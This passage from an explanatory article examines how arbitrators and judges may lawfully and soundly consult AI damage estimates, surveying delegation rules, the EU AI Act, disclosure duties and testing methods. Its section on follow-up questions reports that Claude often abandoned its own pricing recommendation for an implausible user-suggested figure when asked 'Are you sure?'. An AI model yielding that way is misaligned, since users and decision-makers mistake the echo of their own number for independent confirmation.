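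Article 8.2 is better read as forbidding arbitrators to hand over the task of valuing the loss. An arbitrator who values the loss and then looks at a second figure has not handed it over. The next article supports this reading, because it tells arbitrators to verify what they obtain from AI, do their own research and use the AI's information "as a supportive tool" while guarding against undue influence. They would not need that advice if they had to avoid all influence. But a contractor who lost would argue that any estimate the arbitrator saw could have influenced the award, and the text is loose enough that the arbitrator should settle the point with the parties first. The guideline advises against using a tool if the parties disagree about it.

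The Stockholm-based SCC Arbitration Institute's *SCC Guide to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is easier to work with. It accepts that AI may support arbitrators' decision-making but not take it over, and it asks arbitrators to review and verify AI output before using it. It also encourages them to disclose any use of AI in interpreting the facts or applying the law to them, which covers the hotel estimate because it does both.

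### Rules that allow AI output as a reference

China's Supreme People's Court explicitly allows AI output to serve as a reference, but only as a reference, in its December 2022 opinion on AI in the judicial field. AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes, and the judge remains responsible for the decision. The opinion otherwise promotes AI in the courts, so these limits don't reflect a general reluctance to use it.

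A Chinese judge may therefore look at a suggested sum. Calling the sum a "reference" settles its legal status but reveals little about how the judge used it. A judge who adopted the suggested sum in every case could still call each one a reference. The French and American courts had the same problem with tables and sentencing ranges, and dealt with it by examining the judge's reasoning.

English judges have guidance instead of a statute. The October 2025 version of the judiciary's AI guidance makes judicial office holders personally responsible for whatever they issue in their own name. It treats generative AI as a potentially useful secondary tool, such as for summarising text, but does not recommend it for legal analysis. An estimate of lost profit that requires a chatbot to choose between two occupancy studies is close to the analysis the guidance discourages. A judge who had already chosen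 between the studies and used the chatbot to check the arithmetic would be less likely to conflict with the guidance.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar position in recital 61, part of its explanatory preamble. Under the recital, AI may support judges' decision-making, but a human must make the final decision. The binding part of the Act regulates the tools. Point 8(a) of Annex III classifies a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. It also covers systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as a binding award does.

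High-risk systems are allowed, but they must meet requirements on matters such as accuracy and human oversight. The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will assess compliance. For now, an arbitrator in Paris or Vienna cannot assume that a damages tool on the market has met the requirements.

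The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give some idea of which tools will count as high-risk. Under the draft, "applying the law to a concrete set of facts" covers individual elements of a case as well as the full assessment. A product that estimates the lost profit from the hotel's record would very likely qualify, but a search engine that only retrieves past awards by keyword would not.

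A tool's classification under the AI Act depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, so adding a human reviewer does not change it. Compliance with rules against delegation, by contrast, depends almost entirely on what the human did. An arbitrator who copies a tool's figure is therefore misusing the tool even if it satisfies the AI Act. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify because its provider may never have intended it for tribunals, and the draft says that the circumstances in which a judge uses a system are not decisive.

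Whether a tool is high-risk also depends on who uses it. Point 8(a) does not cover systems for the parties and their lawyers. Party-appointed experts do not count as acting for the court, but a court-appointed expert may. If the same distinction applies to tribunals, the hotel's expert could use an occupancy model without making it high-risk, while a model built for the tribunal's own expert could be high-risk.

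In one of the Commission's examples, a judge finishes a draft, and an AI system compares it with the case file and lists factual questions the draft seems not to address. The Commission would exempt this system because it improves work a human has already completed. The exemption does not apply if the system suggests how to answer a question or otherwise materially influences the findings.

A tool that reads the hotel award and points out that it never discusses guests who postponed their bookings would probably be exempt. One that returns $700,000 would probably not be, even if the arbitrator consults it last, because a figure is a suggested answer. Falling outside the exemption doesn't make the second tool unlawful, but an arbitrator who mainly wants to catch omissions could ask for a list of questions instead of a figure.

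In July 2026 sixteen institutions, including the AAA's international division and Ciarb, asked the Commission to revise the draft. According to the SCC Arbitration Institute (2026), they objected that it treats commercial arbitration institutions as dispute resolution bodies, although an institution only administers a case and the tribunal decides it. They want the duties to apply to systems used by or for the tribunal in deciding the case. The rules would then still clearly cover the hotel's arbitrator, which is probably right.

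### Rules that keep AI away from the evidence

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has a simpler rule. In guidelines issued in November 2024, it told its judges not to use generative AI to assess or analyse evidence or to formulate reasons for judgment. A companion practice note, SC Gen 23, requires an expert witness to get the court's permission before using generative AI to prepare any part of a report.

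If the hotel case were before that court, the judge could not ask a chatbot what the evidence on occupancy was worth, even to check a figure the judge had already reached. The hotel's expert would need permission to have a chatbot draft the report. The judge would not need to consider whether the estimate was a reference point or a default, because the rules would not allow the judge to consult it at all.

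This rule is easy to understand and follow. The less strict rules rely on judges to know how much an estimate swayed them, and a judge who has seen the number may not be able to tell. This rule avoids that problem, but it also deprives the judge of a second opinion that might have exposed a mistake. If the judge overlooked the hotel's slow first month, nobody would find out until an appeal.

Like the California Act, these rules concern generative AI. A regression on public hotel data seems to fall outside them, although it could influence the judge just as much. Because a court cannot easily discover what a judge typed into a chatbot in private, the ban depends on judges being willing to obey it. Sayn's worry that judges would consult the French tables without saying so applies here too.

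### Estimates about people

Most data protection rules would not affect an estimate of the hotel's loss, because the hotel and the contractor are companies. Those rules matter when the estimate concerns an individual, such as a father paying child support or a pedestrian injured by a car.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The word "solely" seems to leave a judge free to consult an estimate, since a human still makes the decision.

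The EU's Court of Justice made that less certain in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender could not explain the score.

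*SCHUFA* concerned lenders rather than judges, but its reasoning would also fit a company that supplied child support figures to family courts. If judges drew strongly on those figures, a father could argue that the company's software had made the decision about him, even though a judge had signed the judgment. That argument would be much weaker if the judge worked out the amount from the parents' means and the child's needs before consulting the software.

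French law has its own rule for courts, in the amended data protection act of 1978. No judicial decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule doesn't contain the word "solely", so judges cannot avoid it just by adding some thought of their own. But it covers only processing intended to evaluate personality, so it would apply to a score for a parent's reliability but not to a calculation of that parent's disposable income or an estimate of a hotel's occupancy.

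A French judge who consults an income calculation must still follow the Cour de cassation's ruling on the child support table, so it can be lawful to look at the figure but unlawful to base the judgment on it.

### Whether "delegate" is too vague

Most of these rules depend on the word "delegation", which none of them defines very well. As a result, careful arbitrators may avoid a useful check for fear of having the award annulled, and others may carelessly assume that signing the award is enough. The losing party has an incentive to argue that almost any contact with an AI system was delegation, especially since the Quebec court annulled the award in *ARIHQ*.

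The EU's experience suggests that a list of permitted and forbidden uses can only partly settle whether an estimate may be consulted. The Commission's draft has about ten pages on justice and dispute resolution alone. It has to distinguish a tool that sorts incoming claims by type, which is exempt, from one that also recommends whether they are admissible, which is not. Sixteen institutions still disagree with the Commission about who is covered. A list also goes out of date quickly when products change every few months.

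Rules that define the technology instead of the use have not worked much better. California's Act and the New South Wales rules both treat a chatbot's estimate more strictly than a regression's, although a judge or arbitrator can hand the decision over to either. The word "delegate" at least concerns how the estimate is used. Courts have also applied it for decades to human experts and tribunal secretaries, so there are some examples to draw on.

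On balance, a flexible standard seems better for deciding what counts as delegation, as long as the rule on disclosure is firmer. A court can check whether the arbitrator told the parties about the tool, but not how much an estimate influenced the arbitrator's thinking. The California Act comes fairly close to this combination. It would have been better with the sentence on independent analysis, which helped define "delegate" by specifying what arbitrators had to keep doing themselves.

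In the hotel arbitration, the parties dispute the occupancy rate, and perhaps whether some guests merely postponed their stay. If the arbitrator can answer each disputed question from the record without the tool, consulting its estimate afterwards is defensible under the California Act, the SVAMC guideline and the better reading of Ciarb's guideline. If the arbitrator can't answer one of the questions and would use the estimate to fill the gap, the arbitrator should go back to the evidence or ask the parties for more.

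## Testing what the estimate measures and how far it can be wrong

An estimate can be bad even if the rules allow it. The arbitrator should find out how the tool performs on other cases before looking at its figure for the hotel. The arbitrator can do this without the figure, using the tool's documentation, its results on past awards and trial runs on invented cases.

Arbitrators should check the tool before seeing its estimate, because the figure affects how they judge the tool. An arbitrator who expects about $860,000 and sees $850,000 will probably find the tool's documentation convincing, while one who sees $400,000 will look harder for flaws. The figure may also pull the arbitrator's own assessment towards it, and learning afterwards that the tool is unreliable may not undo that. An arbitrator who checks first can leave the estimate unopened if the tool proves unreliable.

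### Is calculating damages mainly mathematical?

Many practitioners would see little need for these checks. In the *2025 International Arbitration Survey* by the law firm White & Case and Queen Mary University of London, 77% of respondents thought it appropriate for arbitrators to use AI to help calculate damages, costs and interest. Supporters said the task was mainly mathematical and called for precision rather than discretion. Respondents were told to assume that the tribunal would oversee the process and review the output, so they did not endorse copying a figure into an award.

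All the quantum experts interviewed for the survey had profound reservations about AI systems' figures because they could not see the method or assumptions behind them. These experts have an interest in keeping this work. Their objection is also weaker against a system that returns a spreadsheet showing every input, though someone still has to decide whether those inputs are right.

In the hotel case, the disputed input is the occupancy rate, and each percentage point is worth $14,400. The rate is a counterfactual, meaning it describes how many rooms would have filled without the breach. The hotel was closed for those 120 days and has no booking records for them, so even a tool that multiplies perfectly depends on somebody's judgement of the rate. Wolters Kluwer's *Is Arbitration a Probabilistic Game?* argues that the inputs to damages calculations usually rest on human judgement, even when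 the arithmetic is neat.

Other answers in the survey fit poorly with the mathematical view. Only 31% of respondents approved of arbitrators using AI to assess the merits or accuracy of submissions or evidence. Choosing between two occupancy studies is an assessment of evidence, so anyone who approved of the first use but rejected this one should want AI to do only the multiplication.

The parties could reduce the task to a calculation by agreeing on the assumptions beforehand. Wolters Kluwer's *Quantum on Autopilot* proposes that they buy a ready-made economic model and attach it to their contract, so that an AI system later only has to apply it. The hotel contract, for example, might have valued each day of delay at $7,200, based on 60 occupied rooms with a margin of $120 each. This could work well for standard contracts, as clauses fixing a daily sum for delay already do, because the parties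 themselves have agreed on what would have happened without the delay. The hotel and the contractor never did so.

### What the makers trained the tool to predict

The documentation should identify the tool's target, which is the quantity it was trained to predict. The most important distinction is whether the target is an award or a loss, but smaller differences can also change the figure substantially. An award may include interest and legal costs, or may already be reduced for the owner's share of the blame. The DataJust team had to reverse such reductions by hand.

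The human-rights benchmark is a good example of how to describe a target. Pu and colleagues specify that their models predict the total for the whole case, not the sum per applicant, in euros at the date of the judgment, unadjusted for inflation. A hotel tool built this way would need the year of each award, or it would treat $700,000 in 2006 and in 2026 as the same amount.

Whether a tool counts as accurate also depends on what it is compared with. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), researchers compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges who sentenced the defendants in two fictional cases. Nobody knows the correct sentence in these cases, so the researchers used the judges' average as the benchmark. All the models deviated less from that average than the judges did, and the researchers concluded that well-prompted models may sentence more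 accurately than people.

That conclusion goes too far, because a program that always returned the judges' average would get a perfect score on this test without reading the file. The experiment is good evidence that the models could predict a typical sentence in those two cases, but it can't show that they would detect what makes a case unusual, which is often what the parties are arguing about.

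### The past cases and the missing ones

An AI tool produces an estimate by comparing the present case with a set of past cases, called a reference class. A tool built on 5,000 construction awards may have only a handful about new hotels of about 100 rooms. The arbitrator should ask how many similar cases the tool has, how it measures similarity, and when the most recent of those awards was made.

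The date matters because the mix of cases changes over time. In the human-rights data, 25% of the judgments from mid-2019 to late 2021 awarded nothing for suffering, compared with 33% of later ones. A model tuned on the earlier judgments therefore predicted awards for a different mix of cases.

Researchers often have good reasons to leave cases out. Pu and colleagues began with 18,367 judgments and kept 14,575. The excluded judgments included some in which the Court had combined the sum for suffering with other compensation. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) excludes Chinese cases that involved several charges, a life sentence, a death sentence, or no prison term. Its results therefore provide no direct evidence of how well the system would handle a defendant facing two charges.

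Other cases never reach the data because they settle without an award, and parties probably settle more readily when good records make the loss hard to dispute. If so, the remaining awards include too many involving hotels with poor records. Most commercial awards are also confidential, and only 39% of respondents to the Queen Mary survey favoured publishing them even in redacted form. One interviewee noted that in some jurisdictions many awards become public when the winner seeks to enforce them. A collection of those awards would overrepresent losing parties who refused to pay.

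A tool that models the loss itself avoids most of these problems, but its data have gaps. *Is Arbitration a Probabilistic Game?* warns that the data behind a damages model may contain no example of a once-in-a-century event. If the hotel's 120 days fell during an epidemic or a world's fair, a model fitted to twenty years of ordinary bookings would estimate the loss poorly.

### How large the errors are

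Suppliers may advertise a tool's average error, which can be misleading. The best model in the human-rights test missed by about €9,900 on average, but half of its errors were below about €2,300. A few large awards account for much of the difference. Its average error was about €126,000 on the 118 of 2,897 awards above €50,000. An arbitrator should ask about the errors in cases similar in size to the one at hand.

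A legal expert defined in advance a group of especially hard cases, including those that combined several applicants with several violations. The best model's average error on these 699 cases was about €21,000, more than twice its overall average. Judges may most want a second opinion in these cases.

A model's size and the help it receives don't reliably show how well it will predict. Among the language models that were prompted without special training for the task, one of the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, had the lowest average error, about €10,800. When Pu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 up to five similar past cases with their awards, its average error rose from about €16,300 to €22,100. Test results are therefore still needed when a supplier says its product "looks at comparable awards".

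Some of this error may not be a mistake. Pu and colleagues note that several sums may be defensible on the same facts, but they count every departure from the Court's figure as an error. Their results also come from compensation for suffering and may not carry over to lost room revenue.

### Whether the range can be trusted

A tool should give both a single figure and a prediction interval, which is a range meant to contain the true figure in a stated share of cases. 80% intervals are well calibrated if about 80% of actual results fall inside them.

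Testing the estimates requires past awards that the makers held back when they built the model. A model can do well on the cases used to build it and still do poorly on new ones. The held-back awards can stand in for future cases because the testers know the results, but the model was built without them.

Suppose the hotel tool's makers held back 200 awards for testing, and 160 of them fall inside the tool's 80% intervals. The tool looks perfectly calibrated. The arbitrator then asks how it did on hotels with fewer than 150 rooms, because the hotel in this case has 100.

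| Held-back awards | Number | Inside the 80% interval | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small hotels | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| All other projects | 170 | 148 | 87% |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 80% |

The tool's 80% intervals contain the true value about as often as they should overall, but only because intervals that are slightly too wide for other projects offset ones that are far too narrow for small hotels. In this arbitrator's case, the tool's 80% interval would contain the true value closer to 40% of the time.

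Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, even with only thirty cases. If the intervals really did cover 80% of small hotels, a result of 12 or fewer out of 30 would occur about twice in a million tests. The share they actually cover is less certain and could plausibly be from about 25% to 58%. The arbitrator should also choose the group before seeing the results, because anyone who checks dozens of groups will find some that look bad by chance. A very narrow group, such as three small hotels with delays of exactly four months, would prove almost nothing.

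The makers can correct the interval using the tool's past errors. For each of the 30 small hotels, they divide the error by the full width of the tool's interval, then rank the results from smallest to largest. For an 80% interval, the 25th result sets the new margin (31 × 0.8 is 24.8, rounded up). If that result is 1.5, the new interval should extend 1.5 times the old width on each side of the estimate. An interval that reached $100,000 on each side was $200,000 wide, so it would now reach $300,000 on each side. This technique, called conformal prediction, works on average for new cases that resemble the old ones. The new interval may be too wide to help, but the arbitrator would then at least know how little the tool can contribute.

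Language models' intervals have often contained the true value much less frequently than their stated confidence levels imply. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models for population statistics such as disease rates and salaries, with a 95% interval for each. The intervals contained the true figure 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Letting the models reason for longer did not consistently help, but conformal prediction brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found a smaller gap on rough estimation questions, where 99% intervals contained the answer 65% of the time.

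Neither study tested estimates of damages, and newer models may be better calibrated. But a chatbot will give a range whenever a user asks for one, and the user can't tell from the answer whether anyone has tested it.

### Repeating and rewording the prompt

Unlike an ordinary statistical model, a language model may give different answers when it receives the same inputs. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 American appeals on which the judges had split, asking each model 20 times who should win each case. Even with the models set to be as predictable as possible, Claude 3.5 changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared some of the conflicting answers found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to the arguments.

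Those models date from 2024, but later ones have shown the same problem. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 decide which of two answers was better for each of 500 prompts and then repeated the test unchanged. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result changed on 21.2% of the prompts. A developer comparing products may care mainly about the overall score, but an arbitrator deciding a single case needs to know how often individual results change.

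Rewording the question can also change the answer. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), rewording changed between 13.8% and 23.3% of the verdicts that five fairly small models gave on 30 human-rights cases, although the facts and the legal authority stayed the same. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models as graders and separated the effect of wording from the variation between identical runs. Agreement was least stable when the models had to choose a point on an ordered scale. A sum of damages is more like a point on a scale than a yes-or-no verdict is, so estimates of damages may be especially sensitive to wording.

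The arbitrator can use an invented case, such as an 80-room hotel that opened 90 days late, to test how much the model's estimates vary. They can enter the same prompt ten times, then try several rewordings that keep the facts the same, and also reverse the order of the two sides' evidence. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Jev, an AI model built for quick decisions, had to choose between two safety programmes. Jev chose the more effective programme 99.6% of the time when it was presented second, and 65.6% of the time when it was presented first.

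If the answers for the invented hotel range from $300,000 to $600,000, no single answer deserves much weight. The arbitrator could decide in advance to use the median of ten runs, which at least prevents picking a favourite. The arbitrator should also note the exact model version and repeat the test if it changes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that several of its results on legal-rule questions no longer held six weeks later. One change was an improvement, with GPT-5.4 now answering all 74 questions in one set correctly, but even an improved model should be retested.

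A model that always gives the same answer may be consistently wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports a test on contracts. In one set of runs, the answers to 24 of 30 questions never changed, and three of those 24 were wrong. Agreement between runs also does not measure how far reasonable people would differ. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found that models broadly matched people's views of what is reasonable in 25 legal questions, but the models' answers were more alike than the people's. If ten runs all estimate a loss between $690,000 and $710,000, that is therefore no evidence that ten arbitrators would agree so closely, or that the loss lies in that range.

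### Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

Both people and AI models can shift their estimates towards an irrelevant number. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a shoplifting case along with the total of two dice and asked for a sentence of between three and nine months. The average sentence was 6.25 months when the dice totalled 3 and 6.55 months when they totalled 9. They modelled their experiment on an earlier one with legal professionals, in which the same totals led to sentences of 5.28 and 7.81 months.

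The model's shift of 0.3 months is much smaller than the humans' 2.5, but the comparison probably overstates how well the model resists the influence of the dice. Jev spreads its probability over the permitted sentences, and the researchers calculated the average. Its confidence was low throughout, and when a model spreads its probability widely, the average stays near the middle of a three-to-nine-month scale whatever the dice show.

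Evidence on other models is mixed. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models were less affected by such numbers in price negotiations, and another in which stronger GPT models were still affected even when told to ignore the number. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models shifted their scores for a set of texts when the prompt included an earlier score. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that confident models were less affected by irrelevant numbers, whether or not their answers were right. A tool may therefore keep its figure under pressure even when the figure is wrong. Owusu and Feldman also found that high numbers had more influence than low ones, which would tend to favour claimants who ask for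 too much.

In a damages case, the amount claimed is the number most likely to skew the estimate, because it appears throughout the file. The arbitrator can test for this by running the invented case twice with identical evidence, once with a claim of $500,000 and once with a claim of $3 million. If the estimate changes, the arbitrator should omit the amount claimed from the prompt for the real case. Where the law forbids awarding more than a party requested, the arbitrator can apply that limit afterwards.

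Follow-up questions can cause the same problem. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026), asking Claude "Are you sure?" often led it to replace its own price with one the user had suggested, even an implausible one. ChatGPT changed its recommendation more cautiously. An arbitrator who mentions a provisional figure of $864,000 and then questions the tool's answer may get that figure back and mistake it for independent confirmation.

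### When the tool learns from its own influence

A tool that affects awards also affects the data used to build its next version. Suppose tribunals deciding similar disputes over hotels finished late would award between $500,000 and $900,000 on their own, a spread of $400,000. They all consult a tool that estimates $700,000, and each moves its award 40% of the way towards that figure. The lowest award rises to $580,000 and the highest falls to $820,000, which narrows the spread to $240,000.

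The makers then retrain the tool on these awards. Because the awards are closer together, the new version reports a narrower interval and seems more certain, although nobody has learned more about how many rooms the hotels would have filled. The calibration test won't reveal the problem if the held-back awards come from the same period, because the tool has drawn those together too. If tribunals move 60% of the way because the interval is narrower, the spread falls to $160,000.

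Retraining need not push the estimate further and further from the truth. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses models that influence the outcomes they later learn from. In the simplest version, each new estimate is a weighted sum of an independent signal and the previous estimate. Suppose tribunals' own assessments average $864,000, the tool starts at $700,000, and tribunals again move 40% of the way towards its estimate. The average award is then 0.6 × $864,000 + 0.4 × $700,000, or about $798,000, and this becomes the retrained tool's estimate. The next two rounds give about $838,000 and $854,000, and the estimates keep approaching $864,000.

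Hardt's result applies to the estimate, not the width of the interval, so it doesn't remove the false certainty. The correction to the estimate comes entirely from the tribunals' own assessments, so if those share a bias, the tool will settle on the biased figure. If tribunals simply adopted the tool's answer, retraining would return $700,000 every time.

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the effects of such a loop may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. The arbitrator should therefore ask whether any awards in the training or test data came from tribunals that had consulted the tool. The best test set is recent awards by tribunals that had not consulted it.

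## Telling the parties, and what they can agree to

Suppose the hotel tool does well in every test, and the arbitrator consults it without telling the parties. It returns $700,000, and the arbitrator awards that sum. The hotel expected $864,000 and has a fair complaint even if $700,000 is correct, because it never had a chance to respond to the figure. The hotel might have pointed out that the tool compared it with airport hotels, or that a trade fair took place in the third month. Arbitrators also normally rely on objections like these to find out whether a figure is correct.

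Courts long ago limited how arbitrators can use their own expertise. In *Fox v. P.G. Wellfair Ltd* (1981), the owners of defective flats presented uncontradicted expert evidence to an arbitrator with technical knowledge of buildings. The arbitrator privately disagreed with the evidence and awarded far less, and the English Court of Appeal set the award aside. Arbitrators may use their own knowledge to understand the evidence, but they must warn the parties before using it to supply evidence of their own. Since this rule applies even when the parties chose an arbitrator for that expertise, it is hard to see why arbitrators could privately rely on software the parties didn't choose. The law firm Mayer Brown sees the same danger under English and French law when an award rests on AI material that the parties never had a chance to address.

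This doesn't require the arbitrator to disclose every calculation. It is harder to decide whether to disclose an estimate of 57% from a chatbot that was given only the two sides' occupancy studies. A language model also draws on its training, and the user can't tell how much of the 57% came from the studies. It is therefore safer to treat the figure as outside the record unless the arbitrator can derive it from the evidence without the tool. The arbitrator could instead call it analysis of the record, like a law clerk's memo, which judges don't show to the parties. The distinction could matter in California, where the new duty to disclose covers only AI information from outside the record.

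### Two judges who consulted ChatGPT

On 7 June 2024, a judge at the district court of Gelderland in the Netherlands decided a dispute between neighbours, one of whom had built a roof extension that shaded the other's solar panels. The judge had to value the lost electricity. With ChatGPT's help, the judge estimated that panels from 2009 last 25 to 30 years, settled on 27.5, and put the average price of electricity at about €0.30 per kilowatt-hour.

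Both figures are plausible, but they affected the result. The panels were about 15 years old, so a life of 27.5 years left 12.5 years of future loss. Using either end of ChatGPT's range, 25 or 30 years, would have left 10 or 15 years of loss, a change of one fifth.

Dutch law gives the judge a partial defence. Judges may estimate a loss that nobody can measure exactly, and they may rely on commonly known facts without proof. The price of electricity is close to common knowledge, but the lifespan of fifteen-year-old solar panels is not, even if a chatbot can give an answer. The judge named the tool in the judgment but did not include the prompts or any sources behind the answers. If the judge had written to the neighbours first, one might have produced the manufacturer's warranty and the other an actual energy bill.

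Colombia's Constitutional Court considered a more elaborate use of ChatGPT in judgment T-323 of 2024. The mother of an autistic child had asked the courts to make a health insurer waive the fees for the child's therapy and pay for transport. She won, and the insurer appealed. In January 2023 an appeal judge in Cartagena upheld the ruling in a judgment that quoted four questions to ChatGPT and its answers. One was whether an autistic minor is exempt from the fees. Another was whether courts should grant claims of this kind, which was very nearly the question the judge had to decide.

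The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process. It reasoned that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, who had reached and justified a decision based on the law before using it. The Court did not give judges general permission to do the same. They may not substitute generative AI for their own reasoning, they must verify what it produces, and they must make clear how they used it and where the results appear in the case, so that the people affected can contest them. The Court also ordered the body that runs the judiciary to issue guidance, and that body did so in December 2024.

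The Cartagena judge disclosed much more than the Dutch one, including the questions put to ChatGPT, which the Constitutional Court could then examine. Still, in both cases the parties first read about ChatGPT in the judgment, when they could appeal but could no longer change the judge's mind.

### Who should produce the estimate

The simplest approach is to leave estimates to the parties' experts. If the hotel's expert uses an occupancy model, the contractor can ask which hotels went into it and have its own expert rerun it without the ones it disputes. The arbitrator never has to operate or defend a tool. The drawbacks are that the parties must pay for two experts, and each expert will probably choose assumptions that suit the client. The arbitrator can reduce the second problem by telling both experts to run their models on the same assumptions, which shows how much of the gap between their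 estimates comes from the models.

A party might instead submit a tool's output with no expert to explain it. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary's rule-makers published a proposed rule for this situation, Federal Rule of Evidence 707, for public comment. If machine-generated evidence would have to pass the reliability test for expert testimony when a witness gave it, a court could admit it without an expert witness only if it passed the same test. Output from simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

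The comment period for proposed Rule 707 closed on 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual timetable, which runs through the Supreme Court and Congress, it could not take effect before 1 December 2027. It would cover only evidence that someone offers, so it would not apply to a figure that a judge looks up alone. It also would not bind most arbitrators, who generally don't have to apply the rules of evidence. A federal judge could refuse to let the hotel submit a chatbot's estimate and still ask the chatbot privately without violating Rule 707.

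A tribunal can also appoint its own expert, with written instructions that both sides have seen. This suits cases where the parties' experts are too far apart to reconcile, or where one party can't afford an expert. The parties can question the expert, who can explain why the model left out certain hotels. But it adds a third fee, and a tribunal may be inclined to trust the expert it picked. The arbitrator in the Italian *Sacheri* case went wrong by letting an outside expert supply the whole analysis.

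The cheapest option is for the tribunal to run the tool and send the parties the inputs, the output and the tool's version for comment. It is also the most awkward, because the tribunal then has to rule on objections to evidence it produced itself. The parties can't cross-examine a chatbot, and they may hesitate to tell the person deciding their case that the prompt was poor. The hotel's arbitrator has little reason to choose this option, since $864,000 of lost profit is at stake and experts are already involved. It makes more sense in a small case decided on documents alone, provided that commenting on the estimate doesn't cost more than the point is worth, although the Dutch judge could have asked for an electricity bill instead.

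### What a useful disclosure contains

A disclosure should allow a party to make a specific objection. A sentence in the award that "the tribunal used AI tools" is close to useless, since neither party can do anything with it.

| What the arbitrator discloses | An objection it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The product, its exact version and the date of the run | That version did badly on small hotels |
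| The full prompt and every document supplied | The prompt left out the contractor's occupancy study |
| Every output, including runs the arbitrator discarded | The arbitrator kept the highest of ten answers |
| What the figure estimates and how large its errors usually are | It predicts awards, not lost profit |
| How the arbitrator means to use it | The arbitrator is treating it as correct until someone disproves it |

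It helps if the arbitrator circulates the proposed prompt and documents first, and runs the tool only after the parties have commented. Neither side knows whom the answer will favour when they comment, so both have more reason to object to real faults. If the supplier refuses to reveal which past cases the tool uses, the arbitrator should disclose that too, and the parties can argue that the estimate deserves no weight.

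Existing rules are vaguer than this. The California Act requires "appropriate" disclosures without specifying their contents, as WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) points out, and the Act doesn't explain when letting the parties comment would be impractical. In March 2025, the AAA and its international division issued guidance asking arbitrators to disclose their use of generative AI when it materially affects the process or their reasoning. The arbitrator must then judge what was material, and may honestly believe that a figure had no effect when it did. A stricter and simpler rule would require disclosure of any AI estimate of a disputed amount.

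The parties can settle most of this at the start. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) notes that the Ciarb guideline includes templates for an agreement on AI use and a procedural order. A member of the AI task force at the International Chamber of Commerce, another large arbitration institution, says the ICC will soon have a framework too (Bolado, 2026, *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority*).

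### Agreeing on a formula or an expert

Disclosing an AI estimate lets the parties respond to it. Whether they can also agree to be bound by it depends largely on what they delegate.

The parties have the most freedom when they agree on a formula, such as the $7,200 a day that the hotel contract might have fixed for delay. An arbitrator who applied that rate would delegate nothing and would only have to decide how many days of delay the contractor caused. But English courts won't enforce a sum out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance, and French judges can reduce one that is manifestly excessive.

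A contract could also use a software tool's output as the formula. It would need to name the version, list the inputs and say what happens if the supplier withdraws the product. Otherwise "the tool's estimate" might be $700,000 when the parties sign and $500,000 when they have a dispute. Even then, this is riskier than agreeing on a daily rate. Both companies can multiply $7,200 by 120 before signing, but they can't work out what a model will estimate from facts that don't exist yet.

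The parties can instead choose binding expert determination, in which they name someone, often an accountant, to fix a figure that they promise to accept. In *Jones v Sherwood Computer Services* (1992), the English Court of Appeal ruled that the buyer and seller of shares were bound by the accountants' figure because the accountants had answered the question assigned to them in the contract. The court did not ask whether the answer was correct. An arbitrator who applies such a figure differs from the one in *Sacheri* because the parties themselves took the question away from the arbitrator.

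The parties give up a lot in return. The expert may not have to hear argument or give reasons unless the contract requires it. The winner gets a contractual right to the money rather than an award that courts abroad must enforce under the New York Convention, the main treaty on arbitral awards. This can still be a sensible choice for two companies with lawyers and a single technical question to settle.

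An AI-drafted award goes further than either, since the AI system gives the first answer to every question in the case, including liability.

### The AI Arbitrator, step by step

The AAA launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. The launch announcement, the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), limited it to construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator could decide on documents alone. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page now offers it for commercial cases of the same kind. The procedure comes from the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026):

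1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the procedure. If the respondent refuses but the contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case goes ahead in the ordinary way.
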